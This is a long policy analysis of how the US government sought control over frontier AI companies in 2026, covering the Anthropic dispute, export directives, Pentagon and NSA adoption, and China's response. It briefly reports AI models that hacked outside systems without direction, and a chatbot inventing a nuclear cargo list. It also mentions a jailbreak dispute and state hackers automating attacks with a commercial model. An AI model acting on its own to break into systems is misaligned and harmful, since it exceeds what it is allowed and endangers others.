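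Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. It told agencies to strengthen their networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also called for better tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Three days later Trump signed a memorandum intended to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The Congressional Research Service noted that developers could decline to join the voluntary scheme and that 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. It also warned that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would give spies a new target.

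### The June directive and GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the export directive that led the company to suspend both models for everyone. The directive barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so cutting off only foreign nationals would have been difficult.

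Lutnick said his concern was technology essential to national security. There was also a dispute about a possible jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, which the government feared adversaries could exploit. The directive soon led to negotiations. After meeting company leaders at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. RUSI reports that the meeting settled little, but that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is.

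OpenAI then showed the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do, and officials asked it to limit the release. On 26 June it released the models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Bad news" in announcing the change. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had cleared the models for a broad launch.

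### The secret framework and the public accord

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the executive order's deadline, but did not publish it. By then, lawmakers were attacking the government's "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The framework was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

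The White House took a much more public approach on 29 September, after a series of safety failures in which AI models hacked outside systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's endorsement of self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

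### From contract terms to nationalisation

These measures gave the government very different amounts of power over the companies. The table puts them in rough order, together with stronger measures that it threatened or discussed:

| Degree of control | What the government decides | Example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | How its own staff may use a model | The demand for "all lawful uses" |
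| Exclusion | Whether agencies and their contractors may use a company's products | The supply chain designation |
| Early access | When it sees a model, if the company agrees | The 30-day scheme |
| Limits on release | Who may use a model, and when | The June directive and the limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| Compelled supply | What a company must provide, and on what terms | The threat to use the Defense Production Act |
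| Part-ownership | Some of how a company is run, through shares or board seats | None, though Trump has favoured buying stakes in AI companies |
| Nationalisation | Everything, as the owner | None |

The order of these measures is only rough because a measure's effect depends on how far the government takes it. For example, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have cost the company more than a brief limit on a release.

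Aschenbrenner had predicted in 2024 that the government would combine frontier AI research into one national project. Others, who forecast "soft nationalisation", thought this legally and politically unlikely because the companies were so valuable and so much of the economy depended on them. They expected the government to add controls one at a time as its security concerns grew, from monitoring and contracts to licences and board seats, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

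Events in 2026 fit the forecast of soft nationalisation better than that of a single national project. Within five months the government had used several kinds of control without taking over a company. But the controls did not tighten steadily. Hegseth threatened to compel supply before anyone outside Anthropic had seen Mythos, and the September accord required less of companies than the June directive had. The soft nationalisation forecast is also easy to confirm, because its supporters listed thirteen groups of possible controls and almost any intervention would fall into one of them. It would be harder to defend if models became much more dangerous and the government added no new controls, or if the government skipped the milder controls and bought a company.

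### What prompted each step

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an attempt to gain control, but news of a capability did not start it. The argument over terms began months before Mythos and concerned models that the department had been using for more than a year. Hegseth's praise for Claude helps explain why he wanted it without restrictions, but the immediate causes of his action in February were his new contract policy and Anthropic's refusal to accept it.

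The courts disagreed about the motive. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in his announcement, which supports Lin's view. The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth also forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic on non-military work. Political hostility fits that decision better.

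The executive order is a much better example of a response to information about a model's capabilities. Trump signed it eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and it dealt with the kind of ability that had caused the alarm. Its contents mostly fit a desire to defend American networks, but the NSA could also use early access to look for flaws in foreign ones. The order makes the government's access subject to requirements on how it uses a model, but the details depend on the unpublished framework. The order also does not show that the NSA wanted its new role, since the president may have chosen the agency simply for its expertise.

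Trump and Sacks wanted American companies to release models quickly to compete with China, so they cut the government's early access under the order by two-thirds. Commercial pressure also favored the cut. Rivalry is predicted to make governments seek control or faster progress, but in this case the two aims conflicted.

The June directive also followed new information, since the dispute over the jailbreak was about how easily someone could misuse Fable 5. It is harder to tell whether officials wanted to prevent misuse or keep the model from rivals. Restricting foreigners' access would not stop an American criminal, which suggests that rivals were the main concern. But officials may have wanted to prevent misuse and used export controls, which are designed to restrict foreign access, because they were the only tool available. The Commerce Department, which issued the directive, is not a national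 security agency, but it gave national security as the reason.

In the clearest case, OpenAI told the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do, and the government asked it to restrict access to them. The request is unlikely to have come from hostility towards OpenAI, which had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The restriction lasted only twelve days, which is more consistent with caution than with an attempt to gain a lasting lead. During that time, though, the government's chosen partners had access to the models when most of the world did not.

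The hacking incidents showed that AI models could cause harm without anyone directing them to. This was more alarming than earlier news, but in September the White House responded more mildly and settled for promises. Officials had finished the secret framework by then and may have thought it sufficient, or they may have been unwilling to slow American companies.

These steps are not independent tests of the prediction, because the same president and many of the same officials were involved throughout, and each decision changed what companies expected next. A government with different officials, or one without an existing quarrel with Anthropic, might have handled Mythos differently.

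### The government's case

The Pentagon's supporters argue that an armed force cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to forbid lawful operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued this against Lin's ruling in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not leave commanders uncertain about a tool they rely on. As an example, Michael said in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits.

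A commander would understandably find that unacceptable, which is a good reason to choose another supplier but a much weaker reason to punish the company's dealings with everybody else. Anthropic also had less power than a veto over operations, because it had no technical means of stopping the Pentagon from breaking the agreement.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the executive order as a "common-sense approach" that would preserve American "global dominance in AI and cybersecurity", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. She presented the order as both protection from a danger and a way to stay ahead in AI, which covers both sides of the prediction.

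### Secrecy, bargaining power and access for allies

The liberal Center for American Progress, in its analysis of the framework, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both argue that the government created a licensing system while denying it. *What Should Be Done* calls the result an involuntary system of approval in advance. The timing supports them, because OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI also had a valuable relationship with the government to protect and might have agreed anyway.

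According to an analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system that had no basis in law. This is a limited safeguard, because a request that a company accepts never reaches court. When Anthropic did sue, one court gave it temporary relief within weeks and the other refused. Lin's final ruling took more than five months, about as long as the best models have recently stayed ahead of their open competitors on cyber tasks.

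The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June directive may have been justified. It objects mainly to the lack of public rules. A president could, for instance, secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, and without published criteria outsiders would struggle to detect this. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with public disclosure and court review.

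*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, makes a narrower proposal. It notes that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It suggests that independent research centres that already do secret work for the government could check the assessments, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would take time and money, but it would keep the tests classified and reduce a conflict of interest, since the NSA may want to use the models it is judging.

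RUSI is more concerned about what it calls capture. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with the government alone, and one that has just been labelled a security risk cannot easily refuse a "voluntary" request. Companies may also welcome a system that gives officials more power over their products, because being a trusted partner can help them win government contracts and keep competitors out.

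The June directive showed that users in allied countries could also lose access to a frontier model overnight because of a dispute between the US government and one company. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on the release and export of American models could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. If so, the limits could reduce the American lead they are meant to protect.

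## How the US military and spy agencies buy, build and use frontier AI

While officials argued with Anthropic over its terms, the armed forces and intelligence agencies were under orders to adopt frontier models quickly. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed one such order, a strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. On 5 June, Trump signed another, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also covers the intelligence agencies. It replaced the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden had signed in October 2024.

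### What the orders ask for

| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Hegseth, January 2026 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | "Responsible speed" | The latest models in use within 30 days of public release | The best models available to national security staff "without delay" |
| Rivals | Avoid losing ground to competitors | "Military AI Dominance" | A "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries |
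| Safety | Tests of frontier models, a list of prohibited uses, and precautions for high-impact ones | Accept imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than delay | Reliable and controllable AI, with rigorous testing |
| Human control | A responsible human chain of command | No specific requirement | Commanders remain accountable, and the Pentagon updates its rules on autonomous weapons |

Hegseth's instructions are better evidence of his priorities than the word "dominance". He told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly seven leading projects put AI into use and report the results to his deputy every month. He asked for no comparable measure of safety. He named testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and he set up a board that could waive any requirement not written into law. Military exercises that made no serious use of AI could lose funding.

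The memo left in place an older directive that requires people to exercise appropriate judgement over autonomous weapons' use of force, but Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. He also wanted systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what they do and correct them. Controllability is a real safety requirement, but making commanders accountable is a weaker one, because an officer can be accountable for a decision he had only seconds to check.

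Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and warned that the United States could fall behind, so fear of rivals cannot by itself explain the change between the two presidents. They differed mainly in how much risk they would accept to move quickly.

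Biden's memorandum also contained a precaution against the security dilemma. He asked officials planning secret tests of whether AI could help make chemical and biological weapons to ensure that nobody mistook the tests for weapons development. The public text of Trump's replacement lacks this instruction.

These documents show what leaders ordered and which reasons they were willing to give in public. They are weaker evidence of private motives, because leaders also write them to impress Congress, suppliers and foreign governments, and because each of the three documents has a classified annex. They are also poor evidence that news of a particular capability caused the rush. Hegseth signed his memo three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Trump signed his two months after the announcement, but he mostly repeated Hegseth's demands for speed and for freedom from suppliers' restrictions.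 His most striking addition was that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or alter it without the government's approval. That demand reads more like a response to the quarrel with Anthropic than to Mythos.

### Why the NSA kept using Mythos

In April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, had labelled the company a supply chain risk. One of its two sources said that other parts of the department were using the model too. About 40 organisations had access at the time, and most of those outside the NSA were searching their own systems for flaws. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model, but the later press reports about Chinese networks suggest that the agency's use was at least partly offensive.

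The NSA declined to comment, so the reported reasons for its continued use of Mythos come from other officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), which reprints a *New York Times* report, says the intelligence agencies' classified networks did not have enough of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed. Mythos could also run on older chips, so Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using it. Switching to ChatGPT would also have required a separate deal, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA.

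In May the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract for the NSA. It left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had insisted on, and prohibited using the model on Americans' data. Officials said the spy agencies could accept this because the law already limits their surveillance of Americans. The White House wanted other companies to sign similar contracts.

This weakens, but does not refute, the Pentagon's claim that a security agency cannot work under a supplier's restrictions. The NSA does not fire weapons, so it had less reason to care about Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare.

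On 1 May Michael, who is also the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to DW. Trump's June memorandum allows this kind of exception. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but permits waivers of up to a year for urgent operations, testing and other critical work.

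The NSA's conduct fits the prediction better than either policy document does. The agency learned that a model was dangerously good at hacking and kept using it despite its own department's ban. But it bought access to the model and left Anthropic in control of it.

### Eight suppliers and one portal

On the day of Michael's remark, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Not all of them supply frontier models. Nvidia, for example, designs chips, and Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly provide computing power. SpaceX is included because it had merged with xAI, which makes the Grok models.

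All eight accepted "any lawful use". The Pentagon said the technology would help staff combine data, understand what was happening and make decisions, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

GenAI.mil is the main way for most military staff to use a frontier model. The portal opened in December 2025, offering Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified information. In the Department of War announcement, Michael said there was "no prize for second place" in the race for AI dominance. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from 1.2 million in May 2026 to almost 1.7 million in July. That is more than half of the three million people Hegseth wanted the portal to reach.

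New models arrived much more slowly than the 30 days Hegseth had ordered. ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), 13 months after OpenAI and xAI had won their Pentagon contracts. The chip shortage delayed the newest versions of ChatGPT for classified use. Hegseth's target is therefore poor evidence of how quickly his department could deploy new models.

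The number of users is also a poor measure of how useful the portal is. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to email or build agents with it. Stanley had told Congress in May that the department had already deployed more than 60,000 agents through the portal. Both statements could be true if the agents were simple or only some staff could make them. Another official had ordered staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the office, which would raise the usage figures whether or not the work improved.

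The Pentagon also asked for models that behave differently from the public versions. It wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A public chatbot may refuse to discuss explosives or targets, which an army has lawful reasons to ask about. But a model that rarely refuses is less likely to refuse an unlawful request, so the user's judgement and the chain of command matter more.

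### What the armed forces do with the models

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* mentions reports that US forces used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro and then in the attack on Iran. The attack came after Trump banned Anthropic's products, but during the phase-out period.

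The Pentagon has not explained exactly how language models helped find targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons.

A model can still contribute to deaths if people trust its answers too readily. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, describes two cases of misplaced trust. In one, military leaders nearly sent a strike team to seize a Chinese cargo ship because a chatbot had invented a cargo list that included nuclear weapons. In the other, officials' reliance on AI led to an air strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed more than a hundred people. Both accounts are brief, cover events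 that *Futurism* had reported earlier, and do not show that competition with a rival caused the errors. The errors still show why it matters that Hegseth's office measures speed. Stanley told Congress that Maven and its data platform had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. That left less time to notice a mistake, unless the checks became equally fast.

### What the Pentagon meant by "government-owned environments"

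In March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic, Stanley said the department was "pursuing multiple LLMs [large language models] into the appropriate government-owned environments". He said that engineering work had begun and that the models would be ready for operations "very soon". He could have meant that the Pentagon was training its own models, adapting open-weight ones, or installing commercial ones on its own networks.

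Installing commercial models is by far the most likely meaning. *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* (Curry, 2026) gives the full quotation in an account of plans to replace Claude with OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok. Moving models "into" an environment also implies that they already exist. *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Michael said in the same month that the Pentagon had deployed OpenAI's technology in the previous few weeks and that Gemini would be next. Installing commercial models still takes engineering work, because classified networks are cut off from the internet and staff have to connect each model to military software and data.

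What the Pentagon delivered also fits this reading, because none of it required the government to train a frontier model from scratch. Michael estimated that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models. Maven had switched months earlier. The versions on GenAI.mil are commercial models modified for government use, which TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* lists as ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government.

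It is less clear how good the replacements are. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he had led the campaign against Anthropic and had a strong motive to say so. In late October, Toh and Mullins were still unsure whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement (*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026).

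beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, quoting *MIT Technology Review*, describes a separate plan for secure sites where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, allow in only company staff with security clearances, and test the idea on unclassified data first. Training at government-run sites would be in-house development, although the underlying models would still come from companies.

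The plan also carries a new security risk. Training a model on a secret report changes its weights, so parts of the report may remain in the model, whereas a model that only reads the report to answer a question keeps none of it in its weights. A later user without the right clearance, or anyone who stole the trained model's weights, might be able to extract those parts.

### Whether the government could train its own frontier model

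Trump's memorandum makes buying AI the default but allows agencies to develop it internally when security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable. Interest in having the government train its own models predates the dispute with Anthropic. Biden had already told the Energy Department to run a pilot project on training at frontier scale.

The government could obtain the hardware for a single training run. Suppose a run takes 10^26 operations, the threshold at which a since-repealed 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government. If each Blackwell chip performs about 0.9 × 10^15 useful operations a second, the run would need around 31 million chip-hours, which would cost about $90 million at $3 per chip-hour. If each chip and its cooling used 2 kilowatts, one of the Pentagon's planned 100-megawatt centres could hold 50,000 chips and complete the run in 26 days.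 A run ten times larger would take most of a year.

A company spends far more than this to stay at the frontier. It pays for experiments, failed runs and further training, then must start again within months to keep up with competitors. It also needs many chips to answer users' questions.

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a Pentagon request to Congress for $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027, about 2 percent of the proposed defence budget, for data centres and chips that the government would own. By comparison, Stanley said that frontier AI companies had raised over $120 billion in 2025. The spy agencies' separate $9 billion request is mainly for running models that companies have already trained. As of May, Congress had approved neither request, though the administration was moving $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity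 sooner.

Even with approval, the Pentagon would not get chips quickly. Stanley said new infrastructure had previously taken three to five years, so the Pentagon planned to use companies' existing capacity in the meantime. In November the Army invited private developers to lease land on nine bases for data centres and the power plants to run them. A commercial data centre on a base is still commercial, but it may be easier to guard there. Stanley said Iran had attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

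The Energy Department's **Genesis Mission** is the government's most plausible base for a large training programme. Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and apply AI to research. A month earlier, the department and Nvidia had announced plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. The 10^26-operation run would take about 13 days using all of those chips. In his strategy, Hegseth tells the Pentagon to use the mission's computing platform, and in his memorandum, Trump tells the Energy Secretary to use the mission to apply AI to national security.

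Still, the mission's purpose is scientific research, and scientists in many fields will want the machines. A lack of skilled people may limit the department more than a lack of chips. Its 17 laboratories have roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, but experience in building frontier models is concentrated in a few companies, which can pay leading researchers far more than the government does. In his memorandum, Trump tells agencies to address this by using special pay and hiring rules and setting up a reserve of outside AI experts who can help when needed.

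The government therefore has, or could soon have, enough hardware to train a large model, but it has not shown that it can assemble a team able to keep one at the frontier. Companies could close this gap, voluntarily or under compulsion, by sending their engineers and existing models to a government site. A decision to do this would be an early sign of a national project, and outsiders might notice the missing researchers before they learned anything about the model.

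### A lead, defence or independence

Official statements suggest that agencies may be adopting frontier AI to get ahead of rivals, to protect their own systems, and to depend less on any one supplier. In his memorandum, Trump wrote of an advantage over every adversary, but he also told agencies to help AI companies secure their data centres and stop foreign rivals from copying their models. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one company's model, whether Anthropic's or another's, because the best model might change every month.

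Agencies' choices reveal more about their priorities when these aims conflict. The Pentagon gave up Claude, which Hegseth had praised and soldiers were already using, because Anthropic would not remove two restrictions. If the Pentagon had cared only about having the best tools against its rivals, it would probably have accepted the restrictions, at least until it had a replacement. Instead, it put freedom from a supplier's terms first. But the loss may have looked small, because Michael expected to replace Claude within six months. Political hostility to Anthropic also played a part in the decision.

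Unlike the Pentagon, the NSA accepted restrictions to keep Mythos, an unusually capable model. The chip shortage left the NSA with fewer alternatives than the Pentagon had. Its choice shows how much it valued the model's abilities, but not whether it wanted them for attack or defence.

The software the agency chooses to search would be better evidence of whether it is using Mythos for attack or defence. Finding flaws in Windows could serve either purpose, because governments and companies everywhere use it, but searching products that only Chinese organisations use does little to protect American networks. Promptly reporting most of the flaws in widely used software to its makers would also point to defence, because the agency would be giving up the chance to use them against others. American officials already have a process for deciding which flaws to report and which to keep, but there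 is no public count of how many flaws found with Mythos fall into each group, even though a count would not identify any of them.

The wish for independence should show up in contracts. Hegseth's strategy requires systems with parts that staff can replace quickly, which makes it easier to change suppliers. An agency seeking independence would pay for a second model even if it was worse than the first, while one seeking a lead would try to get a model before anyone else or ask the company to withhold it from other customers. The eight agreements fit the aim of independence better, because the companies sell similar technology to many other customers, including some abroad.

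Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon in a dispute with any one of them but leaves it dependent on the industry as a whole. Toh and Mullins trace that dependence to decades of the military handing more of its weapons and technology work to private companies. Government-owned data centres would only partly reduce the dependence, because the chips and most of the models would still come from companies. If the Pentagon trained a model from scratch when it could buy a better one for less, that would be strong evidence that it wanted either full independence or abilities that no company would sell. As of November 2026, it had not publicly done so.

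## How China and other states have responded

American agencies' rush to adopt frontier AI leads to a race only if rivals respond in kind. American officials name China most often as a rival. Some analysts think China is racing to build the most advanced systems, while others think its government mainly wants to put ordinary AI to use in factories and offices.

### What the Chinese government and its companies want

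Official plans mostly support the view that China puts industrial use first. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" policy calling for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China's latest five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing power and to evaluate models, according to The Cairo Review. A government rushing to build superintelligence would be more likely to concentrate chips and researchers than to spread them across the economy.

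Reuters found a similar priority in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Beijing encourages distillation because small models are cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing. The government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models, but many researchers distil them. For example, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train an Alibaba model.

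People who think China is racing can point to a 2017 State Council plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. They can also note that DeepSeek has long described AGI as its goal, and that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has designed a flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, several times the size of its current one.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can try to build the most advanced models while its government wants cheap tools for factories. If chips ran short, Beijing would have to choose between these goals. If it diverted chips from thousands of ordinary users to one company's training runs, that would be strong evidence that the state was racing to the frontier.

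The Chinese government has many ways to influence AI companies without owning them, including model registration, data rules and its own purchases. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that a takeover could drive away the researchers who make a company valuable. The state also steers individuals. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 officials were considering such a law and had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss locking down access to their models. The law would be a form of control, and it would come only weeks after Washington had restricted Anthropic's models. Beijing may have been copying the United States, but it would have had reason to protect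 valuable models from theft anyway.

### What the Chinese military does with AI

In a separate review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) often train small systems on the answers of American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a paper from a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit that wanted help with sensitive military software but could not send classified material to a foreign model. The unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise computer code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then analyse video and help choose targets even after losing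 contact with its operators.

These projects are better evidence of modernisation than of a race to the frontier. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and a model small enough to run on a drone is far less capable than the best models. But the papers do show that the PLA wants the capabilities of American models and has found a cheap way to get some of them.

In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA procurement tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI companies are deeply involved in military work. Both can be true, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download and an army can build on them without the company's help. The American armed forces, by contrast, need contracts with their suppliers, and Anthropic has had engineers working inside the NSA.

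Chinese hackers have also used American AI directly. Anthropic reported, in an account RUSI cites, that a state-sponsored Chinese group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group wrote its own software around a commercially available model. This fits the prediction that security actors will see an opportunity in a new capability, but the group did not have to build a model or take over a company to exploit it.

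### Reactions to Mythos

Chinese commentators mostly believed what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in April. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several of their responses, including one from an anonymous security researcher who joked that half the people in the field should jump into a river. One technology magazine defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China were more worried. They pointed out that Project Glasswing's members could find and fix flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies also use, while Chinese security firms had to search for the same flaws alone.

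The IDC complaint describes a security dilemma, since a programme meant to protect its members left outsiders feeling less safe. The harm to China may be smaller than the analysts feared, because fixes to open-source software are public and Chinese users can install them too. But attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, so organisations that learn of it late are exposed in the meantime.

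By late June, Chinese security firms and state universities were building AI agents and training specialists to counter attacks of this kind, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented being unable to use it even for ordinary purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays the report, adds that the officials were drafting sanctions and other penalties against American AI companies in case Washington moved first. Penalties would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does not operate in China. The officials' fear of the model was reasonable, given how the NSA was reportedly using it.

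Officials in Beijing took the news seriously. Their visible response was to strengthen cyber defences and prepare penalties. Eight months after the announcement, there was no public sign of a Chinese crash programme to build an equivalent, although the new cyber agents could also be useful for attack.

### The November rule on overseas computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has both eased and reinforced its controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). On 31 May the bureau reminded exporters that they also needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries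 (Quartz, 2026).

Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad. A company in Beijing, for example, could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing or owning them. A rule that took effect on 19 November addresses this. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote the rule and directed its release.

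Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main provisions:

- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already provide this much power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
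- **Five more countries.** Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for American companies' own operations there.

The rule sets the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia B200 chip can perform about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 36,000, so about 333 of these chips would reach the threshold. At the 0.9 × 10^15 useful operations a second assumed earlier for each Blackwell chip, they would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, and the rule will also affect Chinese companies that rent chips only to answer customers'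 questions.

A developer would struggle to avoid the rule by dividing its work among several sites, each below the threshold, because the rule counts linked data centres as one and training a large model across unlinked sites would be impractical. The rule may still be hard to enforce, because the requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the final customer.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company expect the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a year between releases, the average age of Moonshot's newest model would rise from three months to six. If each new model were still as close to the frontier on release as it is now, the company would be about three months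 further behind on average, and six months further behind just before a release. That is a substantial loss when the best open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but much less than the one- to three-year lead that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

### Whether controls slow China or confirm its fears

The Moonshot estimate comes from unnamed people describing a worst case. The rule requires licences for remote access rather than banning it outright. A company has a reason to exaggerate the damage if it hopes for an exemption, or to play it down if it is looking for investors.

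Z.AI's troubles are firmer evidence of a slowdown because they have already begun. The company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a 3-trillion-parameter model. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later, but it came too late to explain most of the existing delay, so American companies may so far have slowed Z.AI more than their government has. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both pressures as a threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

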